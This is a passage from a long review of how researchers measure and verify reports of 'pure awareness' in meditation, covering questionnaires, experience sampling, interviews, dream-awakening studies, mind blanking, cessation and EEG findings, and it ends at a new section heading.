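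| Factor | Question with the largest weight | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Time, Effort and Desire | Did time seem to pass? | 0.79 |
| Peace, Bliss and Silence | Did you feel relaxed? | 0.82 |
| Self-Knowledge, Autonomous Cognizance and Insight | Did the experience seem to know itself? | 0.70 |
| Wakeful Presence | Was there an experience of "now"? | 0.67 |
| Pure Awareness in Dream and Sleep | Did it happen in dreamless deep sleep? | 0.52 |
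| Luminosity | Was there a brightness that was not visual? | 0.76 |
| Thoughts and Feelings | Did you have thoughts? | 0.81 |
| Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness | Was it like an emptiness or a void? | 0.65 |
| Sensory Perception in Body and Space | Did you perceive things around you? | 0.71 |
| Touching World and Self | Did it have an abstract quality of self-touch? | 0.72 |
| Mental Agency | Did you know you could control your attention? | 0.74 |
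| Witness Consciousness | Did a passive observer seem to be present? | 0.82 |

These factors are ways the remembered episodes differed, and they are not necessarily ingredients of pure awareness. "Thoughts and Feelings" is on the list because some respondents reported many thoughts and others few.

Internal consistency measures how closely the answers to a factor's questions correlate. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7, which nine of the twelve factors reached. A high value does not show that the answers are accurate. "Witness Consciousness" scored 0.82 with only two questions, one about a "passive" observer and one about an "impersonal" observer, and most people would probably answer both alike whatever they had experienced.

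The answers are relevant to Windt's idea of a bare "now" without any sense of succession. Answers about "now" varied almost independently of answers about time passing, as one would expect if these are different experiences. But answers about "now" varied together with answers about "here", although Windt thinks a bare "now" can occur without a sense of "here".

The twelve factors explain 44% of the variation in the answers. The rest includes careless answers and real differences that the factors miss. Statistical rules for deciding how many factors to keep gave numbers from four to fourteen, and Gamma and Metzinger chose twelve because they thought a short list would merge clearly distinct features. A stricter model, in which each question depended on only one factor, fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.71 on an index where good models reach 0.95.

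The survey also included two nearly identical questions about a non-visual quality, one calling it "radiance" or "self-luminosity" and the other asking about being "radiant". Only about half of the respondents gave the two questions scores within 10 points of each other. Gamma and Metzinger suggest that the difference in wording may have mattered, or that people's idea of the target state changed as they worked through the questions. Either way, the survey is better suited to finding patterns across hundreds of people than to comparing one person's score with another's.

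It would help to test whether the same twelve factors appear in a new group of meditators, but nobody seems to have published such a test or a revised questionnaire. Gamma and Metzinger's *Correction* (2024) changes only the data availability statement. The data and all five language versions of the questionnaire are free to download.

### What the survey cannot show

The 2,257 people who said they had experienced pure awareness were 92% of those who answered the screening question, but only 62% of everyone who submitted a response. Gamma and Metzinger accept that their respondents are very unlikely to represent meditators in general. The invitations went first to committed meditators, and a long survey on the subject presumably attracted people with something to report.

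The answers also do not show that pure awareness is a separate state. Respondents rated only episodes they had already classified as pure awareness, with no ordinary calm sittings for comparison. The highest ratings were for well-being and relaxation, as one would expect from almost any pleasant meditation. To find a boundary, researchers would need the same people to rate many kinds of episode. They could then check whether the episodes of pure awareness form a distinct group, with few cases in between. Gamma and Metzinger suspect that the concept has no sharp boundaries.

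The survey also could not establish that any experience lacked content, because it accepted reports of awareness that occurred together with thoughts and perceptions. Researchers could select the people who rated thoughts, emotions and perceptions all at zero, but those ratings show only that the people remember none.

Gamma and Metzinger go too far when they say the survey provides evidence that "non-egoic self-awareness", an awareness that knows itself without a self, exists. The questions behind this factor already contained the idea. In one, respondents rated how well the phrase "an emptiness that has awoken to itself" described their experience. Agreement shows that many meditators find such phrases apt, but it doesn't show how they would have described the experience unprompted.

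Respondents supplied 1,171 written descriptions, of which 841 were usable. Some of these described rare and dramatic episodes in which the division between self and world had vanished, not the quieter state the researchers had in mind. Gamma and Metzinger think their instructions may have encouraged this, since the episodes people remember most clearly are often the most impressive.

Shorter questionnaires have a different weakness. *Determining the depth of meditation through frontal alpha asymmetry* describes the Meditation Depth Questionnaire, which has 30 statements that people rate from 0 to 4. Researchers add the ratings into a single depth score. Some statements are about the disappearance of thinking, but others are about love, devotion and thankfulness. Someone who felt only silence could therefore score lower than someone full of gratitude and thoughts. Researchers interested in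 pure awareness should use the separate answers instead of the total.

### How well people know their own thoughts

All these questionnaires rely on people describing their own minds accurately. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades testing whether they can, using *descriptive experience sampling*, a method he began developing as a graduate student in 1973. Participants wear an earpiece that beeps at random moments during an ordinary day. At each beep, they jot down what was in their mind just before it. Hurlburt or a colleague then interviews them for about an hour to help them separate what they noticed from what they assume must have been there. The first few descriptions are usually poor but improve with practice, so participants repeat the procedure over several days.

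According to Nautilus' *I Didn't Know My Mind Was So Strange Until I Started Listening*, Hurlburt finds that people arrive believing they talk to themselves all the time. When they say they were talking to themselves at a beep, he asks for the exact words. Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues compared the beep method with questionnaires in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* and found that the questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high. They consider the two sets of results impossible to reconcile.

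This is strong evidence that at least one of the methods is badly wrong, more likely the questionnaires. A general question such as "How often do you talk to yourself?" encourages people to answer from their idea of what they are like, whereas in the beep method they describe one moment from a few seconds earlier. But nobody has an independent count of anyone's inner speech to check the methods against, and an interviewer who keeps asking for exact words might teach participants to stop reporting faint or fragmentary speech. One of the questionnaires also asks how often people talk to themselves in particular situations, which is not quite the same as the share of random moments that contain inner speech.

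Asking promptly does not by itself remove the discrepancy. When a beep interrupted people as they read and they were asked only whether they had just experienced inner speech, about 59% said yes. In another experiment, participants trained for four days with beeps and interviews, then read short stories by Fitzgerald and Hemingway. They almost never described speaking the words inwardly. The readers and texts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a yes-or-no question can lead people to report what they assume they experienced, even when the moment has only just passed.

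Meditators may misjudge their thoughts too, perhaps in the opposite direction. Hurlburt's participants often report a wordless sense of thinking something, without an inner voice or picture. A meditator who assumes that all thinking is inner speech could have such thoughts throughout a sitting and truthfully say that the voice had stopped. Investigators should therefore ask separately about words, images and wordless thoughts. They should be especially cautious about reports like "My mind is usually silent when I sit", because the beep method calls such generalisations into question. The MPE-92M avoids this problem by covering a single episode. Some other instruments still rely on generalisations, such as the 237-item inventory in *An Exploratory Analysis of Collective Patterns of Conscious Experience*, by Brazdau, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), on which people rate how often things are true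 of them.

The beep method suits common experiences much better than rare ones. If someone's mind falls silent for two minutes once a month, and the earpiece beeps six times a day, it would take more than six years on average for a beep to occur during one of these silences. An investigator looking for pure awareness would do better to sound the beeps during meditation, or to interview people about an episode they already remember.

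### Interviews about one episode

In a *micro-phenomenological* interview, the best-known method of this kind, the interviewer first helps the person recall a single occasion as concretely as possible, including where they were sitting, what they could hear and how the session began. Once the person seems to be recalling the event rather than commenting on it, the interviewer asks what happened next and how they noticed it, but avoids asking why. A useful question is "When it became quiet, what changed?" The interviewer goes over the same few seconds several times for finer detail, and repeats the description back so that the person can correct it. Afterwards, researchers break the transcript into steps and compare it with other people's.

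The beginning and end of an episode of pure awareness are especially useful to ask about. A person may have little to say about the silence itself, but can often describe the last thought before it, whether sounds faded gradually or suddenly, and how they noticed that it was over. These details also help to distinguish silence from a short sleep. An interviewer can also find out whether "no body" means that the person felt nothing at all or only that the outline of the body had become vague. That may be why interview reports corresponded to the changes in brain activity in Trautwein and colleagues' study of self-boundaries, while answers to standard questionnaires did not.

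An interviewer who asks four times about the same two seconds may lead the person to supply plausible details rather than remembered ones. Interviews also take hours to conduct and analyse, so studies are usually small. Interviews are the best choice when researchers do not yet know which questions to ask, and they should probably come before a questionnaire. Researchers who need to know exactly when something happened, for instance to match it with a brain recording, have to collect reports during the sitting.

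### Ratings during meditation

The simplest way to collect these reports is to ring a bell and ask people what they were attending to. *The Relative Accuracy of Different Methods for Measuring Mind Wandering Subtypes* summarises an experiment by Lu and Rodriguez-Larios in which 25 people who had never meditated tried to attend to their breath. Whenever a bell sounded, they reported whether their attention was on the breath or had wandered. Beginners can answer this easily, but a meditator with neither the breath nor a thought in mind would have no correct answer. A study of pure awareness needs a third option for this state, and probably a fourth for "I don't know".

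Reggente, Kothe and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Depth of Meditation*, compared probes with ratings that meditators started themselves. They analysed data from 34 Vipassana experts with an average of 16 years of practice. The meditators used a clicker worn on one finger to rate their depth from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the culminating state of their own practice. In one 35-minute sitting, a recorded voice asked for a rating every three to four minutes. In another, they gave one whenever they noticed that their awareness had wandered. In both sittings, they rated the deepest point since their last report and then reported how confident they were.

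Meditators gave about 46% more ratings, and were more confident in them, when they started the reports themselves. Reggente and colleagues conclude that this method is less obtrusive and better reflects ordinary practice. With this method, nobody has to break a silence for it to be reported. However, a gong sounded about every two minutes in both conditions to help the meditators refocus, so both sittings were disturbed.

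The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. After each session, the meditators rated its overall depth. In the first session, these overall ratings agreed better with the probed ratings (a correlation of 0.74) than with the self-initiated ones (0.58). In the second, they agreed slightly better with the self-initiated ratings (0.79 against 0.73), which also agreed with more parts of a standard depth questionnaire. Perhaps the meditators needed a session to get used to the procedure. Each comparison is between two judgements by the same person, so it tests consistency more than accuracy.

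Self-initiated reports also sample a sitting unevenly. In half an hour, someone whose attention wanders every minute gives thirty ratings, while someone who stays absorbed gives one. The number of high ratings is therefore a poor measure of how much time people spent in deep states. To estimate that time, researchers should probe at random and ask about the present moment, not the deepest point since the last report.

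Meditators mean different things by "depth". *Drawing the experience dynamics of meditation* (Jachs, Camino Garcia and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1997 study in which Müller found this by comparing meditators' drawings of their depth over time with their answers to a questionnaire about their experience. A rating of 5 might mean bliss to one person and the absence of thought to another. A depth scale can track how close people feel to their own goal, but a study of pure awareness has to ask about thought, perception and wakefulness separately.

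### Drawing the course of a sitting

Asking meditators about each feature of their experience every few minutes would disrupt the meditation. In *Temporal Experience Tracing*, which Jachs and colleagues introduced, participants meditate without answering questions, then draw a line for each feature on a blank graph, with time along the bottom and intensity up the side. A gong sounds every five minutes during the meditation, and these times are marked on the graph to help participants remember when things happened.

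Jachs and colleagues used twelve features, including wakefulness, boredom, effort, clarity, emotion and how wide attention was. Twenty beginners drew their experiences at three-day retreats in Spain, and twelve regular meditators from London did so at home over several months, for 852 sittings in all. Each person practised different styles of meditation: attending to the breath, cultivating kindness, or watching whatever arose. A program then sorted the moments of every sitting into groups with similar values on all twelve features.

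The researchers settled on four groups. Three of them each resembled the aim of one of the three styles and were most common when people were practising that style. The fourth combined boredom, conflict and effort with low clarity and low wakefulness, and it appeared in all the styles. A stretch in a single group lasted nearly seven minutes on average, so one rating for the whole sitting would have hidden any changes between groups.

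The program had no information about which style the meditators had practised, so it is encouraging that the groups matched the styles. But the meditators knew the style, and their teachers had told them what each one should be like and had helped to choose and explain the features. Someone who has just practised kindness may draw a high line for emotion partly because the practice is meant to evoke it. The meditators also drew the curves from memory, though only minutes later, and a person drawing twelve of them may leave out a silence that lasted ten seconds.

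None of the twelve features was the amount of thought, so these drawings could not identify a moment of pure awareness. In *Distilling the neurophenomenological signatures of pure awareness during Transcendental Meditation* (2025), Chandia-Jorquera and colleagues added the missing feature by asking 33 experienced practitioners of Transcendental Meditation to trace the intensity of pure awareness. They compared the meditators with people who had spent the time counting in their heads. The meditators' curves were higher and varied more, regardless of how many years they had practised. The variation fits what teachers of this practice write about people drifting in and out of the state. The higher level is less informative, because counting fills the mind with inner speech and almost any restful activity would probably have scored higher than counting.

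Drugs provide a somewhat better check on the method because the experimenter knows the dose, whereas silence has no comparable dose. In *Time-resolved Neural and Experience Dynamics of Medium- and High-dose N,N-Dimethyltryptamine*, researchers gave people two doses of DMT, a fast-acting psychedelic. The larger dose led to more extreme hallucinations and stronger emotions, as expected if the curves track real changes.

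### Signs of a bad report

Some reports are weak because the question suggested the answer. One item in the MPE-92M is "Did your experience have a quality of deep, unbounded silence?", and a person who remembers only a pleasant calm may well agree. It is better to begin with an open question and use rating scales afterwards. *From the attenuation of self-boundaries to inner peace* reports a study that combined the two, with an open question about what time was like during the event and ratings of time's speed and presence. Investigators can also ask about a few features that no tradition mentions, such as a faint taste, to identify people who agree with everything.

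Borrowed doctrine in a report is harder to detect. A meditator who writes of "the natural state" or "witness consciousness" may be describing something they noticed or repeating what a teacher told them to expect. The vocabulary alone does not make the report false, since people learn the words for their experiences from others. An interviewer can ask them to describe the same moment without those terms, and ask about things the teaching does not cover, such as whether they could still hear traffic. Answers that conflict with what the teacher told them to expect deserve somewhat more trust.

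A long delay makes both problems worse because it allows time for retelling and rereading. Some of Gamma and Metzinger's respondents may have been describing episodes from decades earlier. Fine detail doesn't show that such an old account is accurate, since people can add detail each time they tell a story. Investigators should record when the episode happened and when the person first described it, and ask for any diary entry from the time. For a new episode, they should get a short description within minutes, before the meditator discusses it with a teacher, and keep that version unchanged even if a later interview produces a better one.

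## Telling an empty experience from no experience

Even a description given within seconds can be ambiguous. A meditator who says "there was nothing" may have had no experience, an experience without content, an experience already forgotten, or sensations too faint to name.

The words are the same in all four cases, so investigators need other evidence.

| What happened | Evidence that would favour it |
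|---|---|
| No experience | The person noticed only a jump in time, missed things that happened, and had brain activity like that of known unconscious states |
| An experience with no content | The person remembers having been aware throughout and judges its length roughly right, but finds no content even when offered options such as "something vague" |
| An experience since forgotten | Asking sooner, or giving a cue, brings content back; a distraction before the question makes the loss more common |
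| Content too faint to name | The person prefers "something vague" to "nothing" and guesses what it was more accurately than chance allows |

Researchers cannot tell an absent experience from a completely forgotten one by asking people about it, so they have to rely on brain activity at the time. Sleep is useful for learning which activity to look for, because the same person may describe a vivid dream at two o'clock and report nothing at three.

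### Waking people through the night

In a *serial awakening* study, researchers wake a sleeper several times a night and ask what was going through their mind just before the alarm. Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017) did this in *The neural correlates of dreaming*, waking people at irregular times while they slept wearing 256 EEG electrodes. The sleepers kept their eyes closed and answered over an intercom. They could describe the last thing in their mind, say they had experienced something but could not recall what (a white dream), or say they had experienced nothing.

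The method lets researchers compare experience with its absence within one kind of sleep. Sleepers report dreams after many awakenings from non-REM sleep, which runs from light sleep (N1) through N2 to deep sleep (N3). A few report nothing after REM sleep, in which the eyes move rapidly and the EEG resembles that of waking, although researchers once equated REM sleep with dreaming.

Siclari and colleagues woke 32 people a total of 233 times, then seven trained people a total of 815 times. In N2 sleep, slow activity between 1 and 4 hertz was weaker before reports of a dream than before reports of nothing. The difference was confined to the back of the brain, in the occipital lobes and the neighbouring inner surface of the cortex. Slow waves arise when many neurons in an area fall silent together and then fire again, which seems to stop areas from influencing one another in a stable way. The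 same region, which Siclari and colleagues call the posterior "hot zone", also showed a difference in REM sleep, although only ten people gave both kinds of report in that stage.

White dreams are the most relevant comparison for pure awareness. Twenty people each reported a white dream, a dream they could describe, and no experience within a single night. Slow activity at the back of their brains was weaker before white dreams than before reports of no experience, and did not differ significantly between white dreams and dreams they could describe. The dreams they could describe came with more fast activity in frontal and parietal areas than white dreams did. Siclari and colleagues infer that activity at the back of the brain is a marker of experience, while the frontal difference may relate to recalling its content.

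So people who report a white dream are probably not just assuming that they must have dreamt, because their brains already differed before the alarm. But we can't tell from this result whether the experience was forgotten, faint or empty. The result also doesn't fully separate experience from memory, because people have to remember that they were dreaming in order to report it. If slow waves at the back of the brain prevented even that memory from being stored, a sleeper could have a dream and sincerely report no experience. Siclari and colleagues point out that other brain areas seem to encode and store memories, which makes this less likely but does not exclude it.

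### Testing the posterior region

In a third experiment, Siclari and colleagues predicted reports in real time. They monitored the back region in seven new people during non-REM sleep and woke them when its activity crossed a threshold for "dreaming" or "not dreaming". They were right for 33 of 36 predicted dreams and 21 of 26 predicted absences, or 87% overall. But they woke people only when the signal pointed clearly one way, so the 87% does not measure how well the method would work at an arbitrary moment. In the first two experiments, the researchers also knew which reports went with which recordings when they analysed the data.

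Wong, Noreika and colleagues (2020) withheld that knowledge in *The Dream Catcher experiment*. One team collected 54 one-minute recordings of non-REM sleep from nine people, half of them made before reports of a dream and half before reports of dreamless sleep. A second team tried to sort the recordings into these two groups using the strength of the different frequency bands. It received more information over five rounds, such as which recordings came from the same person, but never did significantly better than chance.

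*The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a commentary on the 2017 study, treats this failure as further proof that serial awakenings produce unreliable results. That conclusion is too strong, because 54 recordings are few and the sorting program had no labelled examples to learn from. But the first team had balanced the stages of sleep between the two groups. If the 2017 difference was partly between lighter and deeper sleep, rather than between experience and its absence, this balancing would have reduced that difference.

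Other researchers accept the finding but think Siclari's team concluded too much from it. In *Scientists identify more precise neural correlates of dreaming*, an article in The Scientist, a member of the team said that a restricted posterior region supports consciousness. The sleep researcher Robert Stickgold replied that the data show only that the region is involved. He compared the claim to explaining a signature by the thumb and index finger while ignoring the brain.

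Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025) pooled 20 sets of recordings in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, covering 2,643 awakenings of 505 people. The reports they could classify by sleep stage break down as follows.

| Stage before waking | Awakenings | Nothing | White dream | Dream with content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 110 | 11% | 1% | 88% |
| N2 | 861 | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| N3 | 64 | 41% | 11% | 48% |
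| REM | 515 | 17% | 2% | 81% |

People woken from deep sleep described an experience almost half the time, so an EEG that shows sleep does not rule out experience.

The researchers also trained programs to tell "experience" from "no experience" in six of the data sets. Given one recording of each kind, the best program would correctly tell which was which about 70% of the time in REM sleep and 59% in non-REM sleep, compared with 50% for guessing. They used only three electrodes, which can hardly isolate a region at the back of the brain. One of the six data sets also came from Siclari's group, so this was not an independent test. The EEG seems to contain some information about whether a sleeper will report an experience, but these programs are far too inaccurate to check one person's claim to have experienced nothing.

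Sleepwalking is a different kind of test because the person is active but may be experiencing nothing. In *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024) interviewed people immediately after sleepwalking and similar episodes. People recalled what they had experienced after 56% of the episodes, reported an experience they could not recall after 25%, and reported no experience after 19%. Reports of experience again followed activation at the back of the brain. Finding this pattern in such different behaviour is encouraging, although Siclari also worked on this study.

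### What a white dream is

The usual explanation of white dreams is that people forget what they dreamed, and there is good evidence for it. In 1973 Cohen and Wolfe had people telephone for the weather forecast as soon as they woke up. White dreams then made up 43% of reports, compared with 18% when people lay quietly for the same length of time. A short distraction can evidently make people forget the content of a dream while leaving them with the impression that they had one.

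Elce, Bergamo and colleagues (2025), in *The individual determinants of morning dream recall*, asked 204 Italian adults to record what was in their mind each morning for about two weeks. On average, they described a dream on 58% of mornings, reported a white dream (a sense of having dreamt without recalling the content) on 14% and reported no dream on 28%. Both white dreams and remembered dreams were more likely after long nights with little deep sleep, as one would expect if both began as the same kind of dream. Older people lost the content more often, as did people who were easily distracted when naming the ink colour of printed colour words. Scores on ordinary memory tests did not predict the loss, which suggests that interference on waking matters more than generally poor memory.

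Peter Fazekas, Georgina Nemeth and Morten Overgaard have proposed that the experience itself is faint, with too little detail to remember. In Aarhus University's summary, the sleeper is like someone watching a badly tuned television with the sound off. A cue could help test this idea, because a well-chosen word might bring back a forgotten dream but could not restore details that were never there. But a cue such as "childhood" may also lead people to invent a dream.

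Windt favours a third possibility, that some white dreams really had no images or thoughts. Her paper *Reporting dream experience* notes that people can report having had a detailed experience without being able to report the details. White dreams are therefore uncertain evidence for an empty experience, because the same report fits a rich dream that has been forgotten. The paper also cites a study in which over a third of reports from non-REM sleep were white dreams, compared with 8% from N2 sleep in the pooled database. This difference suggests that the category depends heavily on how and when researchers ask. Forgetting probably explains many white dreams, and nobody has yet shown that any of them was empty.

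### Experience in dreamless sleep

People can also experience something in sleep that they would not call a dream. In 2016 Windt, Tore Nielsen and Evan Thompson argued that "dreamless" should not be taken to mean "unconscious", and divided dreamless sleep experience into three classes:

- *Isolated images and thoughts*, without the feeling of being in a scene. A sleeper might turn over a sum or see a single shape.
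- *Perceptions and bodily sensations*, such as hearing a door close or feeling the weight of a blanket while asleep.
- *Selfless or contentless states*, in which the sleeper is aware but has no images, thoughts or sense of being someone.

Only the last class is a candidate for pure awareness, but all three can lead a sleeper to answer "I wasn't dreaming". Investigators should therefore ask what was going through the sleeper's mind and avoid the word "dream".

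Indian contemplative traditions describe the last class as *witnessing sleep*, in which the sleeper is aware of nothing except being aware. Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues studied it with micro-phenomenological interviews in *Nothingness Is All There Is* (2022). Many of the accounts shared a phase of "nothingness", with no images and no felt body. People still said they had been "somewhere" and had known about the state while it lasted.

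If the accounts are accurate, they rule out both unconsciousness and complete forgetting. But the experience they describe still has content, because the person feels located somewhere, and by Windt's criterion a felt location counts as dreaming. Researchers also cannot establish from interviews that the person was asleep. Some lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming, can signal from REM sleep with prearranged eye movements. A lucid dreamer who signalled just before the images vanished and again when they returned would mark the interval on the recording without interrupting the experience.

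### Mind blanking

People also report blanks while awake. *Mind-blanking*, an early paper on the subject, distinguishes these blanks, in which people attend to nothing, from mind-wandering, in which their attention has moved to something else.

In *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking* (Munoz-Musat, Le Coz and colleagues, 2025), 62 people watched digits or faces appear about once a second. They had to press a button for each one except the digit 3 or a smiling face. Every 40 to 70 seconds, the task stopped and they reported whether their attention had just been on the task, off the task or nowhere, or said they didn't remember.

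Blanks accounted for 16% of the answers. This agrees with earlier rates of 14 to 18% during demanding tasks, while people at rest report blanks only about 6% of the time. The researchers counted "don't remember" as a blank because people seldom chose that option and earlier studies had not separated the two. However, this combines a possible absence of experience with an admitted failure of memory. Without the "don't remember" answers, the figure would be roughly 13%.

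In the five seconds before reporting that their mind had wandered, people tended to press faster and often pressed when they should not have. They were slower in the five seconds before reporting a blank and missed more of the pictures, though still fewer than a fifth. If blanks were just mind wandering that people had forgotten, we would expect the same hasty presses before them.

The brain recordings also differed. When people were on task, each picture produced a late response about 400 to 650 milliseconds after it appeared. This response was weaker during mind wandering, and the researchers could not clearly detect it during blanks. A program could tell from the recordings whether people were looking at a face or a digit while they were on task or mind wandering, but not during blanks.

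*Predicting lapses of attention with sleep-like slow waves* (Andrillon, Burns and colleagues, 2021) had already linked such lapses to *local sleep*, in which part of a waking brain briefly produces slow waves like those of sleep. These waves appeared towards the front of the head during mind wandering and extended to the back during blanks. That fits the serial awakening studies, in which slow waves at the back of the brain preceded reports of nothing. About 40% of the participants in the 2025 study came from this earlier one, so the two are not independent.

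During blanks, signals from distant brain areas rose and fell more closely in step, but a measure of the information they shared went down. Local sleep might also explain this, because slow waves passing through several areas could bring their signals into step while interrupting the exchange of information between them.

Munoz-Musat and colleagues conclude that a blank may be a real gap in the stream of conscious contents. Their evidence more strongly supports a failure to take in the pictures. Someone who did not register a digit may still have had a vague experience of sitting in a chair. Pressing at almost every new picture also requires little knowledge of what it shows. Researchers disagree about whether the late response is a sign of experience or of preparing to report it.

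Inattention and poor memory are both still possible explanations, particularly because drowsy people are prone to both. Most of the EEG differences remained when the researchers controlled for people's ratings of their own alertness, but a four-point rating is a crude measure of drowsiness. The results do establish that a blank is a recognisable state and not just a careless answer. To find out whether it is ever a state of pure awareness, researchers would also have to ask, "Were you aware of being blank at the time, or did you realise it only when we asked?"

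### Cessation in meditation

Some advanced meditators seek what Theravada Buddhism calls *cessation*, an event in which all experience stops and then resumes, often with great clarity. It is the opposite of pure awareness because awareness stops too. A momentary cessation is so brief that the meditator recognises it only by the break in experience.

The EEG evidence comes from very few people. Van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation "Cessation" Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis*, studied one man and found that alpha-band connections between distant brain areas weakened in the seconds before a cessation and recovered afterwards. *Brain criticality and advanced meditation "cessation" events* also concerns a single participant, the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram, who co-wrote it. He had practised for an estimated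 23,110 hours, and the researchers recorded him 29 times, for between seven minutes and an hour each time.

Repeated recordings can show that a pattern is stable in one person, but several papers about the same meditator are not separate replications. Ingram also co-wrote the papers about his own cessations. The next study needs participants with no stake in the result, though this isn't a reason to disbelieve him. The researchers used involuntary movements in the recording to locate the cessations, and movement can distort an EEG.

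Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, studied three men who said they could stop all experience for 15 minutes or longer. Each man resolved to return after about 15 minutes, then pressed a button as he began and again when he came back. They did this three times in a row in a powerful MRI scanner, which tracked changes in blood oxygen across the brain. For comparison, they silently recounted the past week or counted down from 10,000 in fives.

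Yang and colleagues measured how closely activity at neighbouring points in the brain rose and fell together. During extended cessation, this local synchrony was higher in visual and other posterior areas and lower in the insula, the hippocampus and parts of the prefrontal cortex. They take this as evidence that experience can stop without a general shutdown of the brain.

That is only as convincing as the claim that experience had stopped. The researchers define extended cessation as the absence of *reportable* experience, so an experience that was later forgotten would also count as cessation. In the questionnaire, the men described their typical cessations, which did not establish what had happened in the scanner, and two of them filled it in after data collection had ended. The researchers recorded heartbeat and breathing but report no EEG, the obvious way to check for sleep.

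The comparison tasks are also a problem, because recounting a week uses memory and inner speech, and counting uses inner speech and effort. Almost any quiet state might reduce the activity related to these tasks. One of the men, who used a different technique, also showed some changes in the opposite direction from the other two. Synchrony between neighbouring points is not the same as activation, so greater synchrony at the back of the brain does not directly contradict the sleep studies. But it means nobody can cite the posterior region as independent confirmation that these men were unconscious.

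All three men described vivid clarity and "objectless awareness" on *emerging* from cessation. A meditator could easily attribute that awareness to the preceding gap and report several minutes of pure awareness when those minutes had contained no experience. An interviewer should therefore ask whether the clarity was present during the gap or began with the first sound or thought after it.

### Deciding about one report

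In a hypothetical experiment, a woman with ten years of practice meditates with electrodes on her head. After 18 minutes a bell rings, and the investigator asks what was happening just before it. She says, "There was nothing. Then the bell."

The investigator asks whether she had been aware of the nothing while it lasted. She says she can't tell, and that it was more like a cut in a film. When offered "something vague" as an alternative, she still chooses "nothing". She guesses that the sitting lasted about 12 minutes. The last minute of the EEG shows no sustained sleep but does show a few brief slow waves at the back of the head.

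Faint content is the least likely explanation, since she turned down the chance to report it. Forgetting is harder to rule out. She was questioned at once, but the bell may have disrupted her memory much as the telephone call did in Cohen and Wolfe's experiment. The missing six minutes are weak evidence because they could come from a gap, from forgetting or from being relaxed. Her being awake is also weak evidence, because people doing a dull task report blanks on about one probe in six.

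The comparison with a film and the slow waves both suggest a short lapse, and nothing she said suggests continuous awareness. The investigator should record the episode as "blank, awareness unknown, probably a lapse" and exclude it from the recordings of pure awareness. Excluding a genuine case would lose one data point, whereas including lapses would make pure awareness look more like unconsciousness than it is.

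If she had said, before anyone suggested it, that she knew she was awake the whole time and could have opened her eyes, the episode would instead belong with the reports of pure awareness.

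## Recording the brain during awareness without thought

After excluding episodes that were probably lapses, researchers examine what the brain was doing during the rest. Most use EEG because a meditator can wear an electrode cap while sitting in their usual posture, whereas an MRI scanner is loud and requires them to lie still. The results depend a good deal on who the meditators are, what researchers compare the state with, and how they know when it occurred.

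### Choosing the people, the comparison and the moment

Experienced meditators are more likely to reach pure awareness, but their EEG may differ from other people's even when they are not meditating. It is therefore safer to compare each meditator's EEG across different states. Meditators from a single tradition are doing roughly the same thing, but the results may be specific to their technique.

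Rest is the usual comparison, but it isn't a good one by itself. People resting with their eyes closed plan, remember and daydream, so a difference between meditation and rest may only mean less daydreaming. Silent counting keeps everyone's mind on the same thing, but the difference may come from the counting. Another style of meditation involves the same posture and much the same calm, but a practised meditator may slip from it into pure awareness. *The Neurodynamic Core of Meditation* points out that EEG studies of meditation rarely include an active task for comparison and seldom check whether their results are reliable.

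Timing these states is even harder. *A Methodological Review of Meditation Research* lists an early study of Transcendental Meditation (TM) by Banquet, in which meditators used a push-button code to signal five psychological states. Hebert and Lehmann instead asked meditators for a report when bursts of theta activity appeared in the EEG. Bursts at the front of the head coincided with reports of "drifting".

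Many researchers avoid such interruptions by telling people which state to enter and analysing the whole recording. But if a meditator's mind is silent for 20 seconds of a two-minute recording, five sixths of the data come from when it was not silent.

### "Thoughtless emptiness"

*Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation* (Hinterberger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) reports brain activity recorded from 50 people with 64 electrodes. Eight had never meditated. The others practised Zen, Sahaja Yoga, Qi-Gong and other methods, and a few were mediums or healers.

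Everyone first rested, with their eyes open and then closed, and read a text. They then meditated in their own way for 20 to 30 minutes. After a short break, the experimenter asked them to do four two-minute tasks with their eyes closed. They tried to be fully present in the room, to keep their mind empty of thought, to attend to a spot on the forehead, and to visualise and then simply perceive a stream of energy running through the body.

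The main analysis covered 30 experienced meditators, who had practised for 20 years on average.

| Emptiness compared with | Difference during emptiness |
|---|---|
| Rest with eyes closed | Less delta, theta and lower beta activity |
| Presence in the room | Less alpha and beta activity over most of the head, and less gamma in a few areas |
| Attention to the forehead | Less gamma activity in central and parietal areas |
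| The stream of energy | No significant difference |

Hinterberger and colleagues conclude that the meditators were processing less while remaining fully conscious. The drop in delta and theta in the first row is evidence against sleep, because deep sleep produces large delta waves and sleepiness raises theta. However, delta and theta were no lower during emptiness than during the other three tasks, so the drop seems to accompany meditation in general. It may also be partly an after-effect, since everyone rested before meditating and did the emptiness task afterwards. Hinterberger and colleagues acknowledge this and say that another rest period later on would have helped.

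The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that low activity reflects an empty mind, because a mind occupied with a stream of energy should look different. The recordings may have been too short to detect a difference, or the two experiences may have become similar once the meditators stopped visualising. Nobody can tell, because the only check was to ask the meditators afterwards how well they had managed each task. They all said they had succeeded, so their answers could not be used to separate good recordings from bad ones.

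The 17 most experienced participants showed clear differences between emptiness and rest, while the 17 least experienced showed no statistically significant ones. This suggests that the state takes practice, but the contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because an effect can narrowly reach significance in one group and narrowly miss it in another. Across all 50 people, hours of practice were only weakly related to the size of the changes, and almost none of those relationships remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

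### Could a nearly silent cortex support experience?

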